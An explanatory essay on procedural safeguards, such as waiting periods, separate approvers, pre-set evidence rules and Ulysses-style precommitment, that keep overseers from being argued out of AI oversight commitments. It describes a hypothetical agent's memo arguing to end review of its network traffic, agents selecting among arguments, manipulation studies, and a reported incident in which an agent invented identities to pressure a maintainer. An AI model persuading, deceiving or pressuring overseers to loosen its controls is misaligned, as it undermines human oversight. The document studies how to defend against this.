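# Procedural safeguards against being argued out of AI oversight commitments

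## What it means to be argued out of an oversight commitment

Companies that build advanced AI systems put controls on them. For example, staff review the actions of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps), filters block certain commands, and new models are not released outside the company until testing is finished. An oversight commitment is a rule, adopted in advance, that such a control stays in place unless stated conditions are met. The overseers are the people with a say over the control: the engineer who can change a setting, the reviewer who approves the change, and the manager, director or regulator above them. Loosening a control means changing it so that it constrains the AI system less or lets people see less of what the system does, and tightening it means the reverse.

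Overseers sometimes give up a commitment because someone has given them good-sounding reasons to. They willingly loosen a control even though the conditions they set for loosening it have not been met. The reasons may come from the AI system itself or from a colleague whom the system has convinced. A procedural safeguard against this is a rule about who may change a control, when, how and on what evidence. The rule applies even if the argument has convinced the overseers.

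### The network review

A hypothetical laboratory requires staff to review every network request an agent sends to a machine outside the laboratory. After some months, the agent writes a memo to the head of research proposing to end the review. It accurately reports that staff have reviewed 10,000 requests and found no problem, and that the review has slowed the laboratory's safety research.

The memo is good evidence, but it supports less than it seems to. If the requests are independent and the reviewers miss nothing, an agent that sends an average of three bad requests in every 10,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a spotless record over 10,000 requests, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. At 1,000 requests a day, that rate means a bad one roughly every three days. The agent's requests were also under review for the whole period, so the record doesn't show what it sends when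 nobody is checking. And the agent has left out how much harm a single bad request could do. The head of research might think of all this, but if busy might think of none of it.

The memo may also be right. The agent may be harmless, and the review may be wasting people's time. Two errors are therefore possible. A false approval is loosening a control that should have stayed, which here would leave an unwatched channel out of the laboratory. If the laboratory instead keeps a control that should have been loosened, that is a false refusal, and here it would keep slowing safety research for no benefit. A laboratory that never loosened a control would make no false approvals but every possible false refusal, so counting only one kind of error is a poor way to judge a safeguard.

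*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which warnings about manipulation protected people from it but also led to worse decisions when there was none. In the experiment, 120 people made decisions while talking with a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots), which had a hidden goal in half of the conversations. For some participants, a second model monitored the conversation and sent private warnings when it detected manipulation. The model with the hidden goal achieved it 65.4 per cent of the time without warnings and 30.4 per cent with them. When the model was honest, the warnings made people less likely to reach the right decision, by 8.6 percentage points on average. In the scenario closest to an overseer's choice, a coding agent asked for access to files. The warnings cut wrongful approvals by 39 percentage points, but they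 also made participants less willing to grant an honest agent access it had good reason to request. Most of those participants offered narrower access, such as to particular files, which makes the mistake much less harmful than an outright refusal.

### Deception, pressure and true argument

An overseer can lose a control through deception, pressure or argument. In deception, the overseer approves the change because of a false belief. For example, the agent reports 10,000 clean requests when reviewers had flagged twelve. Under pressure, the overseer approves because refusing has become unpleasant or tiring, perhaps after the tenth request marked urgent. The network review is a case of argument, in which the overseer checks the memo, finds every statement true, and ends the review because the case seems good.

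Writers on persuasion usually draw the line elsewhere. Wachowiak and colleagues adopt a distinction between rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and sound arguments, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits biases. They treat deception as a type of manipulation. The media researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Treating rational persuasion as legitimate is fair for most purposes, but it is inadequate for the memo. The reader can inspect each reason in the memo, but the agent chose which reasons to include and knows far more about its own traffic than the reader does.

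Fact-checking works against deception, and a manager's backing helps an overseer refuse under pressure. Neither protects against a memo that persuades without falsehoods or threats, so procedural safeguards have to cover that case. A procedure that works against a true argument will often work against a lie too. A waiting period, for example, lasts the same number of days whatever persuaded the overseer. The exception is a rule that requires evidence, because forged evidence can satisfy it.

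### How well AI systems persuade

The best current measurements come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Each participant held a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, or chatted with an AI about something neutral as a control. In the first three experiments, the subject was one of ten British policy questions, and participants rated their attitude from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

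The human persuaders included laypeople who had won a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The experts could prepare in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes by about 14 points relative to the control. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points and, in the third experiment, the canvassers by 5.9. Debaters coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control, while talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity raised it by 7 pence.

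For overseers, the source of the AI's advantage matters more than its size. The AI systems wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and the limits changed length and speed together, so the experiments do not show that the claims themselves caused the effect. Earlier experiments point the same way, however. They involved nearly 77,000 British participants, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational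 AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Simon recounts that models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to the individual did little.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive effect, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually had (a correlation of 0.05). One lesson is that people are poor at catching falsehoods. The other bears more directly on the network memo. If people are persuaded by the number of claims, a system that states only true ones loses little persuasive power, and an agent with 10,000 logged requests has many true claims to choose from.

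How far these results apply outside the experiments is disputed. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about questions in which most had little at stake, and the effects shrank greatly over the following months. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a sceptical review for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) calls the set-ups contrived and notes that the donations were fractions of a pound. He gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world, and his best guess is that current systems are somewhere between the median person and the median professional in persuasiveness. He also cites a meta-analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference between language models and people, though those studies used older models.

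Simon adds that the hard part of persuasion is getting anyone's attention. That is a serious objection when the target is a voter, but it has much less force when the target is a reviewer whose job is to read what the agent submits. Other differences make the overseer harder to persuade, since the overseer knows the subject, has colleagues to ask and is accountable for the result. It is hard to say whether an overseer is easier or harder to persuade than a voter overall.

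There is also one recent case outside the laboratory. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an agent that was trying to solve a security exercise in late July. The agent attempted to get a harmful change into a real open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. It invented online identities to press one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in. The maintainer refused, and AISI attributes the narrow escape to "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some of its developer's filters, and it cannot say whether the agent took the situation to be real.

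The incident involved deception and pressure, so the maintainer did not have to resist an honest argument. The experiments did test argument, but on members of the public and about public policy, not on trained overseers deciding about safeguards. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) write that nobody has yet studied this threat systematically. They have yet to run their own experiments with human subjects, and they consider only communication that misleads or manipulates. No one, then, has directly measured how true arguments affect overseers. The case for guarding against such arguments rests on inference from voters and donors, and on the ordinary observation that competent people talk themselves and each other out of rules.

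### Training people to resist, or not needing them to

One response is to make overseers harder to persuade. Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961, holds that people who meet a weakened form of an argument build defences against the full-strength version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the theory to AI and cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains in which the resistance extended to arguments that the training had not mentioned.

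Brief training can reduce how much an AI persuades people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. All participants then discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. The warning reduced attitude change by 48 per cent, and telling people which side the model would argue gave no significant further protection. The study has not yet been peer reviewed. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a longer exercise in which people act as a language model in training. The exercise also reduced how often an AI persuaded them, although those who had done it rated one AI persuader, a hotel recommender, as more persuasive than untrained people did.

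A paragraph of text cut the effect by about half, so a laboratory should give its overseers some such training. But the rest of the effect remained, and an agent can submit a new memo next month. Training of this kind also teaches people to notice signs of bad argument. In one large field trial that *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* describes, short videos taught YouTube users to recognise emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating, none of which appear in the network memo. A well-trained reader might notice that the memo is selective, but would still have to decide alone how much the omissions matter, and the agent could answer each doubt with more true facts. Overseers who learned to distrust everything the agent wrote would be harder to persuade, but they would also reject its good proposals. Orchinik and Rand recognise this danger and call for research on making people more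 discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

When a procedure governs the decision, the head of research can read the memo, agree with all of it, and still be unable to end the review that afternoon. The procedure works without anyone having to settle, at the moment of decision, whether it can be rational to set aside an argument one cannot fault.

A procedure can fix who decides, how many people must agree, when they may act, and on what evidence. In the network review, the laboratory could give the decision to someone outside the research group, which has its own reasons to want the review gone, including the delays it causes. It could require two people to approve separately, so that persuading the head of research would not be enough. It could make any change wait until two weeks after the proposal. And it could write down, before any memo exists, what evidence would justify ending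 the review, such as the results of a test in which colleagues plant bad requests among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers catch few of them, the 10,000 clean requests are much weaker evidence than they appear.

Each of these safeguards wastes time if the agent is right. A two-week wait means two more weeks of slow safety research, and the second approver is taken away from other work. An agent might also get around them. If it could have persuaded the head of research to end the review, it might instead persuade the same person to waive the waiting period, with an equally accurate memo about how much time waiting periods waste. The procedure protects the review only if it is at least as hard to change as the review itself.

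## Whether to disregard an argument that seems sound

A rule that keeps the network review going even when the memo has convinced the head of research needs a justification. Setting aside an argument one cannot fault usually looks like stubbornness. The case for doing so here has four premises:

1. Overseers cannot reliably tell sound arguments from unsound ones when the arguer is more capable than they are.
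2. Such an arguer can choose, from all the arguments available, the ones that convince.
3. A false approval can cost far more than a false refusal.
4. Overseers can set the rule before they hear the argument.

If all four hold, a convincing argument alone should not be enough to loosen a control. The laboratory could still loosen the control based on other evidence, which the argument may prompt it to look for.

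### How much a convincing argument proves

Suppose a laboratory receives 100 proposals to loosen controls, 10 of which are right, and its overseers read the case for each. They find 90 per cent of the right proposals convincing, which makes 9. If they also find 10 per cent of the 90 wrong proposals convincing, that makes another 9, so a convincing proposal has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If they instead find 60 per cent of the wrong proposals convincing, that makes 54, and the chance falls to 14 per cent, though the overseers may feel equally sure in both cases.

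If a share p of proposals are right, and right proposals are convincing with probability r and wrong ones with probability w, then by Bayes's theorem a convincing proposal is right with probability pr / (pr + (1 − p)w).

Whether 50 per cent is high enough depends on how much harm mistakes do. If approving a right proposal gains 1 and approving a wrong one loses 10, approving a proposal with a chance q of being right gains q − 10(1 − q) on average. This is positive only if q is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, a convincing argument would raise q above that threshold only if the overseers found less than 1 per cent of wrong proposals convincing.

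The table uses invented figures to compare approving every convincing proposal with approving none. In every case, right proposals are convincing 90 per cent of the time. A negative total means that the rule helps, and a positive total means that it does harm. With other figures, overseers would do better to follow the argument.

| Proposals that are right | Wrong proposals that convince | Chance that a convincing one is right | Loss from a false approval | Chance needed to approve | Total over 100 proposals |
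|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 10 | 91% | −81 |
| 10% | 60% | 14% | 10 | 91% | −531 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 95% | 10 | 91% | +4.5 |
| 60% | 10% | 93% | 10 | 91% | +14 |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.5 | 33% | +4.5 |

So the rule does harm when overseers almost never accept a wrong proposal, when most proposals are right, or when loosening oversight by mistake does little damage. A laboratory in one of those situations should let its overseers act on arguments. It needs to establish this from its own records, because if the agent writes a memo claiming that its proposals are usually right, that memo is another argument from the agent.

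Other evidence can take a proposal over the threshold. If 95 per cent of right changes pass a test and only 5 per cent of wrong ones do, a pass multiplies the odds that a change is right by 19. A proposal with a 50 per cent chance of being right would rise to 95 per cent, which is enough. One at 14 per cent would rise only to 76 per cent, still below the threshold, but passing a second, independent and equally accurate test would raise it to 98 per cent. Nearly all of that increase would come from the tests, since the argument only raised the chance from 10 per cent to 14.

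### Whether overseers can tell

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Scott Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, several of whom were almost as persuasive. Their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong. He concluded that in ancient history his own sense of conviction was no guide to the truth, and that he should keep the view he started with, which was the professors' view. In the formula, r then equals w, and the chance that a convincing proposal is right stays at p.

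Alexander's experience is a good illustration, but it comes from one reader in a field he had never studied, and he says he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. An engineer reading a memo about a network they built is better placed to judge its argument. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that people are poor at noticing invented facts gives the premise some support, but it too comes from members of the public.

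The strength of the premise also depends on what the reader has to judge. An overseer can rerun a calculation or test a configuration without being as capable as the agent that proposed it. It is harder to judge what a memo has left out or how bad a rare failure would be, and the case for ending the network review depends on both. The premise is plausible for such arguments but weak for arguments that someone can check step by step.

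In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, a summary of his 2018 book, Jeremy Fantl (2024) argues that an amateur who meets an apparently flawless argument should lower their confidence in their own view less than an expert should, because the amateur would probably miss a flaw even if there was one. By the same reasoning, the further an AI system is ahead of its overseers, the weaker the evidence their failure to find a flaw provides that its memo is sound, and the less readily they should give way to it.

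A review of Fantl's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that amateurs can usually dismiss such arguments only because they know that experts have examined them and were not persuaded. It adds that an amateur who cannot assess the argument against a belief may be no better at assessing the argument for it. Both points apply to overseers. If the agent knows more about its own traffic than anyone else, there may be no independent experts to rely on. And overseers who distrust their judgement of the memo have little reason to trust their earlier judgement that the review was necessary. A better reason for the laboratory to keep the review is that a mistake would do serious damage and nobody has tested what the agent does unwatched.

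### What selection adds

The ability to choose among arguments can by itself turn the better of the two original cases into the worse one. Suppose any single memo in favour of a wrong change has a 10 per cent chance of convincing the head of research, and the agent writes nine. If the memos succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one convinces is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61 per cent. The agent could test the drafts on a model of the reader and send the best, or send one a month. An honest agent would gain little from doing the same, because its first memo already succeeds nine times in ten.

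The calculation overstates the effect somewhat, since nine memos for the same false conclusion would share some of their weaknesses. A laboratory can reduce the agent's advantage by having reviewers draw their own sample from the logs and ask their own questions, so that the agent no longer controls which facts they see.

### Which mistake costs more

Wrongly removing a control on an AI system often does more harm than wrongly keeping it, because the removal is harder to undo. A laboratory that wrongly keeps a network review can end it next month, but if it wrongly ends the review and the agent sends confidential data to an outside machine, the laboratory cannot get the data back.

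But the loss from a false refusal grows the longer the refusal stands. Suppose that ending the review would gain 1 unit a month if the argument is right, and that a false approval would lose 10 units. The threshold of 91 per cent is then correct if the laboratory will reconsider the decision in a month. If the decision stands for a year, correctly ending the review would gain 12 units, so the threshold drops to 10/22, or about 45 per cent, and the argument that was 50 per cent likely to be right would meet it.

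Sometimes the control itself causes harm. If a review delays an urgent security fix while attackers are exploiting the flaw, wrongly refusing to skip the review may do more harm than wrongly skipping it, even in the first hour. So the premise that wrongly refusing does less harm doesn't hold for oversight in general, and overseers have to estimate the harm from both mistakes for each control.

### Setting the rule beforehand

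Overseers can make those estimates in advance, without the agent's memo in front of them. The rule may also change which proposals reach them. *Ethical injunction*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of a priest who hears a murderer's confession. Breaking the priest's silence seems worthwhile in the single case, but if murderers knew that priests made exceptions for murder, they would not confess, and priests would have nothing to reveal. Similarly, if a good memo is enough to remove a control in a laboratory, any agent or team that wants a control gone has a reason to write one, whether or not the change is right, and the share of right proposals may fall.

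On LessWrong, an "ethical injunction" is a rule against doing something even when one believes it is the right thing to do. Such a rule makes sense when that belief is more often mistaken than correct. Even if the head of research has allowed for their own gullibility and is still convinced, they made that allowance with judgement the memo had already influenced.

People who write a rule in advance know less about the eventual case than the people who apply it, and they may have been wrong. Writing the rule early also protects it from later arguments, including ones that would have improved it.

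### Good's theorem

Decision theory seems to count against ignoring arguments. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the result to evidence that leaves the reasoner uncertain.

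Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the proof. Someone who decides now must choose one act, whatever the evidence would have shown. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each possible result. Let C(h, e) be the probability that the reasoner now gives to state of the world h together with result e, and let U(a, h) be the value of act a in state h. Then:

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ C(h, e) U(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ C(h, e) U(a, h)

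On the left, the act can vary with the result, while on the right it must be the same for every result. Someone who looks at the result can still choose that same act every time, so looking cannot lower the expected value.

The theorem supports reading the memo. An ideal overseer who knew that 60 per cent of wrong memos are convincing would read this one, put the chance that it is right at 14 per cent, and keep the review, so reading it would do no harm. If only 0.5 per cent of wrong memos are convincing, the same overseer would approve the change and be better off for having read the memo. But an overseer who treats being convinced as proof that a memo is right would approve the change in both situations. In the first, they would lose 531 units over 100 proposals and would do better not to read the memos.

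Good's theorem does not cover that overseer, because its proof assumes that people know they will respond to the evidence correctly. Skyrms points this out in *The Value of Knowledge* and gives a counterexample in which a captor is about to put a worm in a prisoner's brain. The worm will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he has no reason to want the experiment.

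Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds even when someone thinks a matter over with no new data, as long as they regard the coming change of mind as learning. Roughly, their confidence in a claim, supposing they will end up 95 per cent sure of it, should already be 95 per cent. Overseers fail this condition if they expect the memo to leave them 95 per cent sure but know that memos with that effect are right only 14 per cent of the time. Dorst's *Evidence* likewise ties the value of evidence to trusting it, because what it supports is likely to be true.

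The proof also assumes that examining the evidence takes no resources and changes nothing else. Skyrms cites a film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Reading memos takes time, and if agents learn that a laboratory acts on the memos it reads, they will send it different ones.

Ahmed and Salow argue that free evidence can hurt even a flawless reasoner. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand and 60 positions, which a viewer can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. When the number is even, the viewer becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. If a bet on odd or even cost 60 cents and returned a dollar for a win, the viewer would therefore always buy the losing bet after looking. The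 example depends on the disputed claim that the viewer cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance provided. Ordinary gullibility is a much better reason for overseers to be careful.

### The dogmatism paradox

A laboratory might defend the review by saying it knows the review is needed, so any argument against it must be misleading. Saul Kripke identified the trouble with this reasoning in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman later stated it in the form philosophers usually quote. If I know something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading, and I should disregard evidence I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it.

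The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives an example of how dismissing contrary evidence can go badly wrong. You know your car is in the car park. A reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like it towed away, and you dismiss the report as misleading. By the same reasoning, you dismiss a call from the towing company, and then the empty space where you left the car. *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* quotes David Hume for the opposing intuition, that "the wise man proportions his belief to the evidence".

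Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Beddor illustrates this in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*. Suppose that knowing something requires 95 per cent confidence and that you are 96 per cent confident. A strong enough report against it lowers your confidence below 95 per cent, and you no longer know that the report is misleading.

Kripke saw that this leaves a harder puzzle, which bears directly on oversight rules. He asked why you shouldn't resolve, while you still have the knowledge, to ignore any later evidence. Beddor answers with a thought experiment by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin that afternoon, which would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Since you know this at midnight, you cannot rationally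 form the intention. Beddor argues that you likewise cannot rationally intend to ignore strong evidence, because you know that ignoring it will be irrational when it arrives.

If Beddor is right, an overseer should not simply resolve to stay unmoved by whatever the agent writes. But this does not count against the rule about the network review, which concerns what overseers do. They can let the memo raise their estimate from 10 per cent to 50 per cent and still have good reason to keep the review, because the threshold is 91 per cent. Beddor also distinguishes intending to drink the toxin from taking steps that will make one drink it, such as visiting a hypnotist. A laboratory that gives the decision to someone else has taken such a step, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

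Fantl accepts the conclusion that most philosophers try to avoid. He thinks people can sometimes know an argument is misleading because they know its conclusion is false, even after they have spent time on the argument and found every step compelling. The standard example is Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. When people do know this, he says, they should not let the argument lower their confidence.

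The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that people would abuse this principle, and that it also permits hiding from evidence. Fantl admits that someone who heard many historians deny that Washington was the first American president would no longer know that he was, so his principle seems to recommend changing the channel before they speak. Fantl replies to the charge of abuse that people can misapply any true principle. For example, it is safe to fire an empty gun, and that remains true even though someone might mistake a loaded gun for an empty one.

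That is a fair defence of the principle, but a laboratory needs a rule that also works when overseers are wrong about what they know. Such a rule does not need Fantl's claim. The laboratory does not know that the network review is necessary, but the calculation still justifies refusing the change because the chance that the change is right is below the threshold.

### Hearing, believing and acting

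Some overseers might protect themselves by refusing to hear the argument at all. Alexander does this with ancient history, where he would rather not listen to a new theory of the Bronze Age. This is sensible for someone who knows they cannot resist such arguments, but a laboratory that never opened the agent's memos would miss accurate reports of faults in its controls. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that people can usefully engage with arguments they know to be misleading without being open to persuasion. A laboratory could get some of the same benefit by having staff with no power to change the control read the memos first.

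Refusing to believe the argument is harder to justify. If the visitor insists on explaining the theory, Alexander will agree that it makes complete sense and not change his mind at all. That is correct if right and wrong arguments convince equally often, but it discards information if right ones convince even slightly more often. A memo that raises the chance from 10 to 50 per cent is a good reason to test that control first.

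Refusing to act on the argument alone keeps that information. The head of research can believe the memo, but the review continues until something else supports ending it. Alexander gives a medical parallel. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore exciting new studies, and then complain that between 50 and 90 per cent of medical studies are wrong. Doctors who wait for further trials and meta-analyses adopt good treatments slowly, but they also avoid a great many bad ones.

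The objection remains that the rule protects mistakes from correction, and it may grow stronger as AI systems improve. A more capable system will probably notice more of the controls that are pointless or harmful, and sooner than its overseers do. If its proposals are right often enough, the overseers should approve the ones that convince them. Suppose wrong proposals convince them 10 per cent of the time, and approving a wrong change does ten times as much harm as a right change does good. Then about 53 per cent of proposals would have to be right. But a more capable system may also be better at arguing for wrong changes. If those convince the overseers 60 per cent of the time, about 87 per cent of proposals would have to be right. Greater ability therefore increases both the benefit lost to the rule and the need for it. Which increases faster depends on whether the system aims to propose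 the right changes or to get its proposals approved.

Alexander concedes that people who never develop his defence are more likely to fall for cranks, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. A laboratory that requires evidence besides the argument can still make such discoveries if the claim can be tested. The network memo's claim can be, because the laboratory can run the test with planted requests. But some claims can't be tested, such as a warning that a control is doing damage that will only become visible in ten years. Requiring other evidence then means refusing until the damage appears, even if the argument is correct.

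## Precommitment and Ulysses contracts

A rule that keeps the network review going is of little use if the head of research can drop it on the afternoon the memo arrives, so the laboratory has to make the rule hard for its own staff to drop. This is called precommitment, which means limiting one's later choices because one expects to choose badly.

### Binding oneself, and binding oneself to influence a rival

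In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) explained why someone who makes the best plan they can today usually won't follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a person gives a reward a weight of 1 if it comes today, 0.5 if it comes tomorrow and 0.4 if it comes the day after. Today, 10 units tomorrow are worth 5 to them and 15 units the day after are worth 6, so they plan to wait. The next day, the same rewards are worth 10 and 7.5, so they take the 10 units. Strotz showed that people can count on keeping to their plans only if the weight falls by the same proportion with each period of delay, so that λ(t) = kᵗ, where t is the delay and k is a constant.

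People who expect to reverse a decision can precommit with a commitment device, which removes the tempting option or penalizes choosing it. Strotz's examples include savings clubs that pay poor interest and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine. The alternative, which he calls consistent planning, is for people to choose the best plan that they will actually follow. A laboratory that expected someone to talk it out of the network review could plan this way by never giving the agent network access.

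Strotz thought people don't precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, and will give something up to keep their options open. A laboratory has the same reason to be cautious about precommitting, since it may learn a great deal about its agents in a year.

Strotz opened his article with Ulysses asking his crew to tie him up, and the political theorist Jon Elster made the story the standard example in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) reports Elster's definition, which says that people commit themselves when they act now to reduce their later options. Doing so must also be easier than making the right choice later without help.

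People also bind themselves to influence someone else. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) imagines a seller who knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

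The bet works only if the seller knows about it, whereas a savings plan works even if nobody else has heard of it. A rule that no memo can end the network review holds the head of research to the plan whether or not the agent knows about the rule. If the agent does know, it also has less reason to write memos designed to persuade.

Schelling points out that the seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party gets nothing. The bet has only moved the negotiation to someone who may be harder to reach or have less reason to give in. Likewise, if the laboratory gives the decision to its security team, the agent can address its next memo to that team. Schelling suggests making the third party costly to reach, betting with several people, or using an institution whose business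 depends on never renegotiating. He also warns that two parties can bind themselves to incompatible positions and reach no deal. A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it adopted a rule that no evidence could satisfy.

### Wax, rope and crew

In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him until they have passed the Sirens, however much he begs. A laboratory could use each of these three mechanisms separately.

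Wax kept the crew from hearing the Sirens while Ulysses listened, tied to the mast. In the network review, the staff who can switch off the review would likewise never receive the agent's memos. This works against any argument, however good, and others at the laboratory can still read the memos. For example, the head of research could read every memo but have no permission to change the review, while a security team could have the permission but not the memos. The wax also kept the crew from hearing Ulysses's own pleas, so the laboratory would similarly have to limit what the head of research can send to the security team, allowing test results but not a summary of a memo.

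Like the rope that held Ulysses to the mast, a precommitment can stop people from acting, so they don't have to resist persuasion. The laboratory could build the review into the network, so that no request leaves without a reviewer's approval and removing that step takes weeks of engineering. But even an urgent security fix would then have to wait for a reviewer.

Ulysses instructs his crew to ignore his later orders. A laboratory could likewise give an engineer who has permission to end the review a written instruction to refuse, even if the head of research gives the order, unless the results of the planted-request test are attached. In the passage Strotz quotes, Ulysses also tells the crew to tie him more tightly if he begs to be released. The laboratory could similarly assign a second reviewer whenever someone asks to end the review without the results.

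Unlike a rope, an engineer can recognise an emergency, but can also be persuaded that there is one when there isn't. The engineer also needs to know when the instruction ends. Ulysses's crew could untie him once they had passed the island, but there is no equally clear sign that an agent has become safe, so the laboratory has to write down what would count as safe.

### Which Ulysses to obey

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The question is easy to answer in the story, because the song takes away Ulysses' reason and following it would kill him. It is much harder to say why an earlier judgement should prevail when the later one is calm and considered.

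Strotz asked which decision should count when someone sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it. He doubted that there was a principled answer, since a person over time is like a series of different individuals. In practice, he was willing to trust people's decisions about periods that were still some way off. That favours a rule written six months before the memo arrives over a decision made after it arrives. But Strotz was concerned with impatience, and a patient overseer may still change their mind about the facts.

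The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a different reason for siding with the earlier judgement. Beck (1989) quotes his case in *Parfit and the Russians*. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, and tells her to regard any later self who asks as someone else. In middle age he asks, and she refuses. Parfit approves, because she made her promise to the young man, who on Parfit's view no longer exists in the relevant sense, so nobody can release her from it.

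Beck objects that this reasoning defeats itself. If the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance, because on Parfit's own account nobody can bind another person by a promise. The wife has aged too, and may no longer be the self who promised. And if enough of the young man survives in the older one, the older man keeps some right to release her from the promise.

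Beck's objection is convincing, and Parfit's reason would not suit the laboratory anyway. Reading a memo does not make the head of research a different person, and if a new head has taken over, the rule binds someone who never agreed to it. Elster later had similar doubts about constitutions, which often bind people other than their authors. The laboratory can still justify the rule, as organisations often bind later office-holders, but it needs a reason that the new head could also accept.

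In Verbeek's account, Ulysses is an office worker who decides to go home to dinner, knowing that he will want to join his friends when he passes their bar. He expects to be sane and sober then, but he has reason to keep to his decision because he distrusts the judgement he will make on the spot, under pressure and with little time. Verbeek contrasts him with an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repulsive and can see that older boys do not. The boy should not bind himself to avoid girls for life, because he has no reason to think his later judgement will be worse.

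Verbeek draws on the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. A patient follows the orders because the doctor is better placed to judge, and stops when the doctor no longer is. On this view, a decision loses its authority if the person can now judge at least as well as when they made it, or learns something that would have changed it.

This creates a difficulty for the network review, because the memo is full of new information. If any new fact reopened the decision, an agent could reopen it every week. The people who wrote the rule expected memos, including convincing ones, and took them into account, so the arrival of one gives no reason to think they were wrong. A test result they did not have would give a reason, as would the discovery that the review itself leaks data. They can make the distinction easier to apply by listing the evidence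 they considered and the evidence that would change their minds.

### Binding directives in psychiatry

Medicine has the most developed form of Ulysses contract, an advance instruction to disregard one's later wishes under stated conditions. In a self-binding directive, a person with a severe mental illness consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment during a future crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of the idea in Germany, the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, and the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances it covers.

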